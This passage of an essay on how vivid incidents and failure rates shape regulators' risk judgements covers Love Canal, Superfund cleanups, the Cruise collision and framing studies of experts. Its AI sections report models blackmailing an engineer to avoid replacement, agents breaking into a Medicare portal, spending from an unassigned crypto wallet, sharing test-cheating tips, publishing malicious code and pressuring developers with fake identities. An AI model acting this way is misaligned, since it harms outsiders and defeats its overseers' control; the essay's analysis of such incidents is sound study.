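Reassuring figures did little to calm residents. The local health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it didn't explain the figures, and they "had no meaning" for residents, who had no reference point for them. A more alarming government study had more effect. It found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, but had no comparison group to show whether this was unusual. Somebody leaked the study before other scientists had reviewed it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page in May 1980. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

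Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein believe the money could have saved far more lives elsewhere, because follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

However, Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the EPA was already drafting such a law before the publicity began. A more recent follow-up by New York's health department also found more premature births than expected among women who had lived in the area. One vivid case can't establish how often cascades mislead regulators, and Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' availability heuristic. They also accept that a publicity campaign can do good by forcing officials to deal with a problem they have long neglected.

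### Cleanup decisions at 130 waste sites

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) later provided a more systematic test, using the Superfund programme. Viscusi and Hamilton collected original data on the cleanup of 130 hazardous waste sites. For each site, the EPA had chosen a target risk, the lifetime cancer risk that would remain after the cleanup. They examined whether efficiency, biased perceptions of risk or politics best explained the targets.

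They found that the targets depended largely on political variables and biases. The regulators' choices were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. Regulators also treated risks to people already living near a site the same as risks to people who might live there one day.

Viscusi and Hamilton then examined the cost of each cleanup per case of cancer averted. They used quantile regression, which estimates an influence separately for the cheap and expensive ends of a range instead of only for the average. Politics had the most influence on this cost among the least efficient cleanups.

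This is some of the best evidence that salience affects real regulators, because the officials were spending real money on real sites. But the results are only consistent with distorted perceptions of risk, because the study inferred officials' perceptions from their decisions. Publicity can also lead to a strict cleanup through political pressure. A site that is often in the news is likely to have organised neighbours and a worried member of Congress, and an official who orders an expensive cleanup there may know exactly how small the risk is. In *Behavioral Public Choice*, Viscusi and Gayer (2015) allow for both explanations, since officials share the public's biases and also respond to pressure from a public that has them.

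House prices give some support to the political explanation. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, community groups gain from lobbying for costly cleanups because other taxpayers pay most of the bill. Hamilton and Viscusi studied homes near waste sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and found that the prices buyers paid implied a value of about $5 million per life, similar to the value implied when workers take dangerous jobs. Buyers therefore did not seem to panic about the risk when their own money was at stake.

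Other critics dispute that the EPA's decisions were irrational. Researchers at Resources for the Future and the University of Maryland examined 110 Superfund sites and concluded that the agency balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. In an earlier work, *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Hamilton and Viscusi themselves blame the law for part of the problem and the regulators for the rest. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* adds that the pair measured benefits mainly in cancer cases, which leaves out harms such as the damage that lead from old mines does to the nervous system.

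Part of this dispute is about whether to compare risk per person or total cases. Suppose ten people near one site each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer, and 50,000 people near another each have a 1 in 100,000 risk. An agency that ranks sites by individual risk will start with the first, where each person's risk is 100 times as high. An agency that ranks them by total cases will start with the second, where it can expect 0.5 cancers instead of 0.01. An economist who counts cases could mistake the first agency's choice for a bias.

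### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

The best-known story about a misbehaving AI model came from a test with a measured failure rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84% of runs, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails described its successor as more capable and sharing its values.

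Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or acceptance. It wrote that Opus 4 preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers, when these were available. The 84% is therefore a failure rate within one contrived situation, and the rate in ordinary use is

(how often such a situation arises) × (how often the model then resorts to blackmail)

If one conversation in ten million resembled the test, and the model attempted blackmail in 84% of those, as it did in the test, it would attempt blackmail about once in 12 million conversations. Anthropic's test measured only the 84%, and nobody knows how often real conversations resemble the test. Readers who remember "84%" without the scenario will vastly overestimate the danger. The test still showed that the model was capable of blackmail, a finding that readers will miss if they dismiss the test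 as artificial.

Retellings of an incident tend to omit the failure rate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) opens with earlier "experimental scenarios where models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down", without giving a rate. This summary keeps the word "experimental", which a headline can easily omit. The paper then presents four more kinds of failure as case studies, including models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

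The test's influence on legislation is hard to trace. California's SB 53, which the legislature passed four months after the system card appeared, mentions neither the test nor the 84%. Its requirement to report deception excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so that provision would not require a developer to report a similar result. Legislators may well have had the blackmail story in mind when they voted, but the statute contains no evidence of it.

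### OpenAI's 19 incidents

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026, by contrast, described real incidents but gave no failure rate. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company came under pressure over another case, in which agents had turned a wiki into a message board for sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by arguing that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and did not say when it had learned of the wiki incident. On 16 September the company published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports.

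A month later the disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described the latest additions, two of which OpenAI had marked "critical". In one of the critical incidents, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning beforehand contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In an incident not marked critical, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it.

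All four incidents added to the page in October had occurred in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. The count grew as the company found and published incidents, so it did not show how often its agents were misbehaving. A reader who watched the page grow might still have thought that the agents were becoming less safe that autumn.

OpenAI did give a rough idea of the denominator. It found the Medicare incident, described below, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If there were two billion runs and all 19 incidents came from them, the rate would be one incident per 105 million runs. This calculation treats the published incidents as the only ones and includes runs in which the agent had no opportunity to harm an outsider, so the rate is less reassuring than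 it sounds. If only one run in 1,000 had internet access, the rate among those runs would be one in 105,000.

Counts are just as unreliable for comparing companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has more entries because it published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, but a customer who read the counts as a ranking would conclude that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Developers that publish no incidents do not appear in that part of the catalogue.

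### Australia and the Medicare portal

One of the OpenAI incidents changed a government's plans. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament.

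OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", but that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it only nine days after OpenAI sent it.

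The government described the incident quite differently. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a media release from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, which referred to "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". Both accounts fit the facts, but OpenAI's focused on the weak server and could have passed for a routine bug report, while Albanese's presented the agent as an intruder.

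The Australian government responded quickly once the breach became public. On 24 September, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Albanese was extremely concerned and thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. A day later, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new regulations might require AI companies to report such breaches. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, which produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November, ministers accepted all of them and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties".

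Officials justified their response with a single example rather than a failure rate. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* opens by saying that the "widely reported" breach triggered it, and calls the breach an early real-world example of the risks of advanced AI. Albanese conceded that the direct implications had been minor, but argued that "in other areas there might be more serious implications" (quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

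This has some features of an availability cascade. Press coverage drew in the government, and the government's reaction made more news. But the government was already considering AI legislation for 2027, so the breach was not the only cause. The recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting does not depend on how often agents break into websites, because a single case proved that a foreign company could breach a government system and leave the government unaware for nearly three months. The case for criminal penalties needs more support, since it depends partly on how often companies fail to take reasonable care. The reporting recommendation is also milder than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no new duty and sets no start date.

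### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US Commerce Department's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had even less public evidence behind it. The reported reason was a possible jailbreak. From that alone, readers can't tell whether officials had seen the technique work, how often it succeeded, or whether it also worked on other companies' models.

A rate may not have been the right basis for the decision. Suppose a model resists 99% of jailbreak attempts on average, but one particular technique works 60% of the time. Anyone who knows that technique will need fewer than two attempts on average to succeed, so the 99% is little reassurance once the technique has spread. In such a case, an official can learn more from a single convincing demonstration than from the average.

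The lack of a comparison with other models is harder to defend. In CAISI's test of agent hijacking, a related kind of attack, attackers succeeded at least once against all 13 models. If every model has some flaw, finding one is a poor reason to restrict a single developer, unless its flaw is easier to exploit or its model is more dangerous if misused. Officials may have believed Mythos 5 was more dangerous because of its hacking ability. The department soon lifted the order, which might mean that it had overreacted or that it was satisfied with changes made in the meantime.

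### The Cruise collision

In all of these cases, regulators reacted to someone's description of an incident. The company involved often writes the first description, and a collision in San Francisco shows how much can depend on what the company leaves out.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. An account that ended at the first stop would have left out the dragging, which was the car's own failure, and described only how the car reacted to a crash that someone else caused.

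Cruise met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later stated that the video it saw had ended at the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to several groups of officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. Cruise's written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging.

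On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so the effect of the omission cannot be separated from that of the crash. The later penalties were for the omission. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums are small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and the suspension cost Cruise far more. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

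Days before the collision, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars crashed 65% less often than human ride-hail drivers. The DMV could have accepted that figure and still suspended the permits, because the figure covered only earlier crashes and the collision exposed a fault in software that every car was running. Cruise recalled all 950 cars to correct the fault.

### When one incident is enough

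Regulators who act on one incident may therefore be reasoning well. A low failure rate from an audit is weak evidence about a failure that the audit could not detect. The Cruise crash revealed a failure that nobody had been counting. Anthropic acknowledged a similar surprise in September 2026, after a fuller review of cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a company's live database. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us".

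Investigating an incident can also reveal its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have access to details of the tools an agent used and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. A regulator can use this information to decide what to fix, which it can't do with a failure rate alone.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate from a single incident by replaying it. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model also created fake identities to pressure the project's developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic and AISI later replayed the episode with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, and newer models did so in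 0% to 13%.

Anthropic doubted that the newer models behaved better only because they recognised a test, but AISI thought this was unclear, because those models mentioned being evaluated far more often. Like the blackmail result, the 83% applies only to a model already in that situation. Replaying an incident is still much better than retelling it, because officials can compare models in the same circumstances.

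### How far one breach should change a judgement

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, can separate a justified reaction from an excessive one. Suppose an official believes that a new agent breaches an outside system either once in a million tasks (a low rate) or once in 10,000 (a high rate). The official puts the chance of the high rate at 1%. Then the news reports a breach. The new probability of the high rate is

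0.01 × P(breach | high) / [0.01 × P(breach | high) + 0.99 × P(breach | low)]

where P(breach | high) is the chance of seeing at least one breach if the rate is high. That chance depends on how many tasks the agent has carried out.

| Tasks completed | At least one breach if the rate is low | At least one breach if the rate is high | Probability of the high rate after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 39% |
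| 100,000 | 10% | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% | Nearly 100% | 1.6% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

After 10,000 tasks, the official should raise their estimate from 1% to 39%, because a breach so early would be very surprising if the agent were safe. After 10 million tasks, the same news should not change the estimate, since even a safe agent would almost certainly have had a breach by then. The news story could be identical in all four rows, so even a vivid account is hard to interpret without the number of tasks. An official who doesn't know that number and considers the four rows equally likely should settle on about 2%.

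If the official could be certain that only one breach had occurred in 10 million tasks, the news would be reassuring, because the low rate implies about ten breaches. But officials can rarely be certain of this. OpenAI, for example, took months to discover some of its own incidents.

The calculation also assumes that the official had thought of the failure beforehand. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so someone who had never imagined that a car might drag a pedestrian while pulling over has to reconsider the whole list of possibilities.

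Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Suppose a restriction would cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the rate is high. The restriction is worth imposing once the probability of the high rate exceeds 5%, so the breach justifies it in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. If the harm would be $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5%. The official's original estimate of 1% was already above that, so the agent should have been restricted before any incident occurred.

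## Whether experts are affected differently

The calculation about breaches assumes that the official already has a sensible idea of how often AI agents fail. Many people would expect an expert to have one, but "expert" can refer to someone with any of at least three different advantages. Somebody who reads that Claude Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios might know the normal range of scores for other models on the same test. They might be good with numbers in general, and see at once that 3.1% failing means 96.9% passing. Or they might have professional experience, such as 20 years of approving or buying products.

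People can have one of these advantages without the others. A veteran inspector at a road-safety agency may be experienced and good with numbers but not know what a normal sandbox result is. A hobbyist who reads every system card may know the normal range of results but never have made a decision that affected anyone else.

### Physicians choosing between surgery and radiation

In the best-known test on doctors, McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation (*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 1982). Some participants read how many patients live, and others read how many die. The numbers below come from a teaching page at Carleton College. The last column applies the salience model's formula to the surgery figure.

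| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation | Salience of the surgery figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 | 0.03 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 | 0.10 |
| Die during or soon after treatment | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Dead within one year | 32 | 23 | 0.08 |
| Dead within five years | 66 | 78 | 0.04 |

Physicians, students and patients all found surgery substantially more attractive when its outcomes were described in terms of survival rather than mortality. *Puzzle*, a short article on Statistics.com, reports that 84% of surgeons chose surgery with the survival wording and 50% with the mortality wording. McNeil's team calls these participants physicians, not surgeons, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

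The salience model predicts this result. The five-year row stands out most among the survival figures, and surgery does better there. The most striking row in the death figures shows 10 deaths against none, which favours radiation. A doctor can know that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths and still think harder about the deaths.

Participants also found surgery more attractive when the researchers identified the two treatments by name. They therefore seem to have already had some opinions about surgery, but the wording still had an effect.

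In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians made real decisions about further treatment. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when the physician described outcomes negatively, but found no significant link between the description and the treatment chosen. This is only weak evidence against a framing effect, because the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation to study, and the patients also had a doctor's recommendation to follow.

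### Intelligence agents and the gist of a number

Professional experience with risky decisions may not protect people from framing. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, a study led by the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna, found that intelligence agents, who make such decisions routinely, showed larger framing effects than college students and were more confident in their decisions. Older adults, whom the researchers had selected to resemble the students, fell in between. Each group made 30 choices between a certain result and a gamble, in gain and loss versions. According to *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, only 36 agents took part, all from one unnamed federal agency, so they may not be typical of intelligence staff, let alone of regulators.

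Reyna explains this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember a number both exactly and as a simple "gist". In the disease problem, the gist of the gain version is that one programme saves some people and the other may save nobody, which favours the certain option. In the loss version, some people die under one programme and perhaps nobody dies under the other, which favours the gamble. The exact numbers favour neither programme because both save the same number of people on average. According to the theory, people rely more on gist as they gain experience, so experts can be more susceptible to framing than beginners. Reyna's team supported the theory by using a manipulation based on it to make the students' framing effects as large as the agents'.

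A preference for gist would matter most when a safety metric is zero. An experienced official might reduce "no failures in 300 trials" to "none" and "three failures in 10,000 trials" to "some", and prefer the first product, although the second has much stronger evidence of safety. This prediction follows from the theory, but the study of agents did not test it.

### Accountants and numerical skill

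Accountants, unlike intelligence agents, need to be good at arithmetic. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 certified public accountants, who had practised for 11 years on average, with 648 students. Each participant answered one problem about a disease and one about a business, with one described in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses.

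The accountants took the gamble 42% of the time with gains and 78% with losses, a gap of 36 percentage points. The students' figures were 30% and 65%, a gap of 35 points. Both groups showed somewhat smaller effects on the business problem, but familiarity with business did not make the accountants less susceptible than the students.

Reyna and Roue's team also gave participants the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.

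| Puzzles solved | Framing gap, students | Framing gap, accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

Students who solved more puzzles were generally more affected by framing, while the accountants' results showed no clear pattern. The accountants scored almost the same as the students, and both groups did better than most people who take the test. The study is therefore good evidence that capable people show framing effects, but it cannot show how accountants differ from people who are bad with numbers.

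The accountants did no better than the students on the Allais paradox. When the alternative was a certain $1 million, 55% of the accountants took a gamble worth $1.39 million on average. When both options were gambles, 85% took the riskier one. Among students, the shares were 54% and 90%. Participants who solved all three puzzles chose the options with the higher average payoff more often, but they still showed the paradox.

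Individual accountants varied a lot around these averages. About half chose the same kind of option in both framing problems. Of the others, 113 switched in the direction expected from framing and 20 switched in the opposite direction. The accountants had no money at stake, and at work they would have a spreadsheet and more than a few minutes to decide.

### Development professionals

Of these studies, *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) has the sample closest to the staff of a government agency. It surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), which was then Britain's foreign aid ministry. These staff prepare the options that ministers and boards choose from. The researchers invited random samples of professional staff, and 43% replied at the World Bank and 72% at DfID.

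The respondents read about a disease that was expected to infect 12,000 people and chose which of two treatments the health authorities should use. One would certainly save 4,000 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000. When the results were described as lives saved, 22% recommended the gamble, compared with 65% when they were described as deaths. The 43-point gap is nearly as large as the 50-point gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students, and it remained when the researchers controlled for seniority, training in economics and work on health.

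The two versions were not perfectly equivalent. The gain version left out what would happen to the 8,000 people the certain option did not save, and because the disease was only expected to "infect" them, a reader could assume that many would recover. Banuri and colleagues argue that this should have made the gamble more popular in the gain version and so reduced the effect. The choice was also hypothetical, although staff answered around the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when their organisations faced similar questions.

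A second experiment in the survey tested whether staff could read a table of results correctly. Some were shown the table as a skin cream trial, and others were shown the same numbers as a study of whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor. Staff had to compare proportions, because the largest numbers suggested the wrong answer. For the skin cream, 65% answered correctly, but only 45% did for the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. People made more mistakes when the data contradicted their views on inequality. If the same happens with AI, an official who distrusts the industry may misread a clear table of failure rates.

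Staff who did better on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to read the table correctly, as were those with a degree in economics. A person can therefore be good at interpreting a table of results and still respond to whether somebody describes those results as gains or losses.

*Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) tested whether education and work experience, which public employers use as qualifications when they recruit, affect people's susceptibility to framing. Students and professionals chose between a certain and a risky option in three hypothetical decisions on economic policy. In all three, most people chose the certain option when they read about benefits. When they read about losses, they had no clear preference in two decisions and leaned towards the risky option in the third. Highly qualified respondents were about as susceptible to framing as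 the rest.

However, Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite Kühberger's review of 136 framing studies, which suggests that experts may be less susceptible than students, though not immune. *Can professionals keep the tiller straight in organizations* (2024) found that professionals resisted reframed descriptions better than they resisted decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar product look good. This result is mixed for system cards, because an old model that scores worse than the new one in every row could act as a decoy.

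### Leong's basketball experiments

The professionals in these studies had experience, numerical skill or both, but the researchers did not measure whether they knew what a normal value would be. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether this knowledge matters. If framing works through information leakage, meaning that readers use a writer's wording to guess what is normal, then readers who already know what is normal should respond less to the wording.

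In the first experiment, 414 students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. They read about a high-school player whose performance was "quite unusual". In the ordinary version of the test, students who read that he "made 40% of his shots" rated his value to the team 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it 3.42. The difference was large (d = 0.81).

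Other students read one of the same two sentences but, instead of rating the player, estimated what share of his shots a typical high-school player makes. The wording changed their idea of what was normal. Those who had read "made" estimated 42%, and those who had read "missed" estimated 49%.

The researchers then passed each estimate to another student as background information. These students read about the typical player and the recruit in both forms, such as "made 40% of his shots and missed 60%", so the wording favoured neither side. They still rated the recruit at 5.50 if the estimate they received came from somebody who had read "made", and at 4.46 if it came from somebody who had read "missed" (d = 0.40).

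So a framing effect appeared among people who never saw a frame. It was about two thirds as large as the ordinary effect, measured in points on the scale. The two effects did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that guesses about what is normal explain all of framing. The evidence also depends a little on eight students who gave the recruit's own 40% as the typical figure. Leong and colleagues excluded them because a figure cannot be both typical and unusual. If they are included, the difference between the estimates falls just short of statistical significance.

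Leong and colleagues say that people draw the same kind of inference about cups of water and coloured dice, where neither description is pleasant or unpleasant. This is their answer to a possible objection based on associations, that the pleasant word "made" makes the recruit look better than others and so lowers the estimate for a typical player.

The second experiment had 364 participants, all recruited online, 198 of them through a notice asking for fans of the NBA, the main American professional basketball league. Participants imagined scouting for an NBA team and rated a player who had either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, which are unopposed shots from a fixed line. Only six of the 122 players in the league's statistics that season did worse than 60%, so a knowledgeable fan should have been unimpressed by either wording. Participants also rated a medical treatment, described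 either as one that 85% of patients survive or as one after which 15% die. They then took a six-question basketball quiz with ten seconds per question.

| Quiz score | Predicted framing gap, basketball | Predicted framing gap, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 6 | 2.27 points | 2.46 points |
| 6 out of 6 | 0.56 points | 2.38 points |

People who knew more about basketball were much less affected by the wording of the basketball question, but their knowledge made practically no difference on the medical question. If they had simply been more careful or more intelligent, they should have resisted the medical wording too.

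The evidence is modest. The researchers measured knowledge instead of assigning it at random, and a decline as steep as the one for basketball would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In an unplanned analysis by gender, which a reviewer suggested, the predicted pattern appeared among women but not among men, who showed no framing effect for basketball whatever their knowledge score. Leong and colleagues argue that this fits their theory, since knowledge cannot reduce an effect that does not exist, but it means the main result depends on the women in the sample. The "experts" were also fans who knew the rules and the league but did not have to hire anyone, so a real scout might behave differently.

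### Whether the results fit together

Most of these findings make sense if experts resist a frame when they already know what is normal for that metric, and otherwise respond much like everybody else. Neither an accountant's training nor an agent's experience could supply a normal number of deaths for an invented disease. Leong and colleagues similarly point out that experiments like McNeil's give doctors very little context, and that a doctor may not know the usual survival rates for a given treatment. The Swedish general practitioners and the health purchasers who favoured relative reductions may also have been unsure of the baseline.

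One weakness of this reading is that the studies differ in more than the kind of expertise. The agents, accountants and aid staff chose between certain and risky options, while the basketball fans rated a single attribute. Experts may resist attribute framing better than risky-choice framing for some other reason. A fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would give the same failure rate in two wordings to people who know the normal range and to people who don't but have equal numerical skill and experience.

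Knowing the normal range would not remove the effect completely, because wording can also imply a recommendation. For example, speakers reported a brilliant research team's successes and an incompetent team's failures. A reader who knows what is normal may still take "99% passed" as a sign that the writer thinks well of the product.

It is also uncertain how well the hypothetical choices predict real ones. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study by Bütler and Maréchal that found framing effects in a Swiss referendum, where the votes had real consequences but the voters were not experts. The study of hazardous-waste regulators examined real decisions by professionals, but it could not separate the effect of their risk perceptions from that of political pressure.

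### AI metrics with no familiar range

The way that knowledge of the range should reduce a framing effect can be written as a short formula. Suppose a reader's estimate of the normal failure rate is uncertain by s percentage points, and the wording provides a hint that is uncertain by h points. If both follow bell curves, a reader who combines them correctly gives the hint a weight of

s² / (s² + h²)

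The file-deleting agent has a 1% failure rate. Suppose readers take "1% failed" as a hint that the normal failure rate is 0.5%, and "99% passed" as a hint that it is 2%, with h = 1 in both cases. A newcomer with s = 1 gives the hint a weight of one half, so the wording shifts their estimate of the normal rate by 0.75 percentage points. A specialist with s = 0.2 gives it a weight of about 4%, so the wording shifts their estimate by only 0.06 points. These numbers are invented, and real readers do not calculate like this, but the basketball results show the same pattern.

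Many AI safety metrics are so new that few readers can know the normal range as a specialist would. An engineer at a road-safety agency can look up decades of crash rates, but a hospital that buys an AI agent has no comparable record of unauthorised deletions or attempts to evade monitoring. The people most likely to know the normal range are those who test many developers' models, such as the CAISI staff who run its hijacking tests. If the basketball result carries over, they should be less affected by a developer's wording than a corporate buyer who has as much experience and is better with numbers.

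Experts' advantage may be limited to subjects they know well. Knowledge of basketball did not help people judge a medical treatment. Similarly, familiarity with hijacking tests may not help people judge a result on deception. Developers also use different versions of the same test, so a specialist who knows one company's usual scores could misjudge another's.

Knowledge can also go out of date quickly. An official who based their idea of a normal sandbox result on Mythos 5 would think the Mythos 5.2 result extraordinary, although Opus 5.5 had done almost as well. Even if the wording didn't influence them, they might badly misjudge how unusual the result is.

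None of the experiments in this section tested serving regulators or corporate buyers on AI safety results. The nearest evidence is the trial of one-page impact cards by Bogucka and colleagues, which included compliance experts but compared formats rather than descriptions of a failure rate. The prediction about specialists is therefore inferred from results on basketball fans. Researchers could easily test it by showing one sandbox result, described as either passes or failures, to evaluators who have seen earlier results and to equally experienced evaluators who have not.

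### Accountability, discussion and staff review

An agency might be less affected by framing than its staff are as individuals. Staff decide on behalf of others, have to justify their decisions, and review each other's work, and each of these could weaken the effect.

Deciding for others appears to make little difference to framing effects. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including 271 financial advisers at a trade union, 237 local government staff and 239 hospital staff. Most of the government and hospital staff held leadership positions. The first three experiments used decisions from participants' own work, such as pension investments and layoffs. Some people decided for themselves and others for a client or colleague. Framing effects appeared in all four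 experiments, and deciding for somebody else did not consistently change them. Each participant saw both the gain and the loss version, so they could have noticed that the two were equivalent.

Mayiwar cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people resist common biases better when they expect to justify their decisions. The Norwegian experiments did not test this, because participants made hypothetical choices that no one would question. The theory is plausible for an official who expects a legislator to ask how many tests failed when a report says "97% passed". But much depends on what the audience wants. Mayiwar also cites research by Dorison and Heller, who found that people trust decision-makers who are sensitive to framing more than those who are not. An official who answers to such a public may have a reason to go along with the frame.

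Banuri and colleagues tested the effect of discussion more directly in a follow-up at a retreat for DfID economists. In the morning, 81 economists answered the disease problem and the table-reading problem alone. In the afternoon, 39 pairs discussed the same problems and answered again. Accuracy on the table rose by about 12 percentage points, although some of the gain may have come from answering a second time. The framing gap on the disease problem was 17 points before the discussion and slightly larger afterwards. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases* reports that discussion removed another bias, the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent on it.

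Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when a problem has a right answer that people recognise once they hear it. The table has such an answer, but in the disease problem either treatment is defensible, so a pair has nothing to correct. This explanation is sensible, but the data are very limited. With about 40 people reading each version, a gap of 17 points could be due to chance, and the retreat had only about 20 pairs per version, too few to detect even a large reduction.

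Both people in each pair had also read the same version, so a pair discussing "will die" had not seen "will be saved". An agency whose staff all read the same system card is in a similar position. Discussion might work better if one staff member first rewrote the developer's results in the opposite form. Nobody tried this at the retreat, so its results are not evidence against the idea.

Review by colleagues can also introduce a frame. Whoever reduces a 319-page system card to one page for the head of the agency must choose again whether to report passes or failures. Banuri and colleagues warn that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices. Outside advisers can have a similar influence. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite Nullmeier's observation that academics who advise governments bring their vocabulary as well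 as their knowledge, and that this vocabulary then shapes the proposals. An agency that adopts a developer's term, such as "not unsafe", may keep using it in its own reports.

An institution can also respond more slowly than its best-informed members. In the rofecoxib case, FDA reviewers knew enough about the normal range to resist the manufacturer's explanation, but more than a year passed before the label changed.

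## Selective reporting, and rules and formats that limit it

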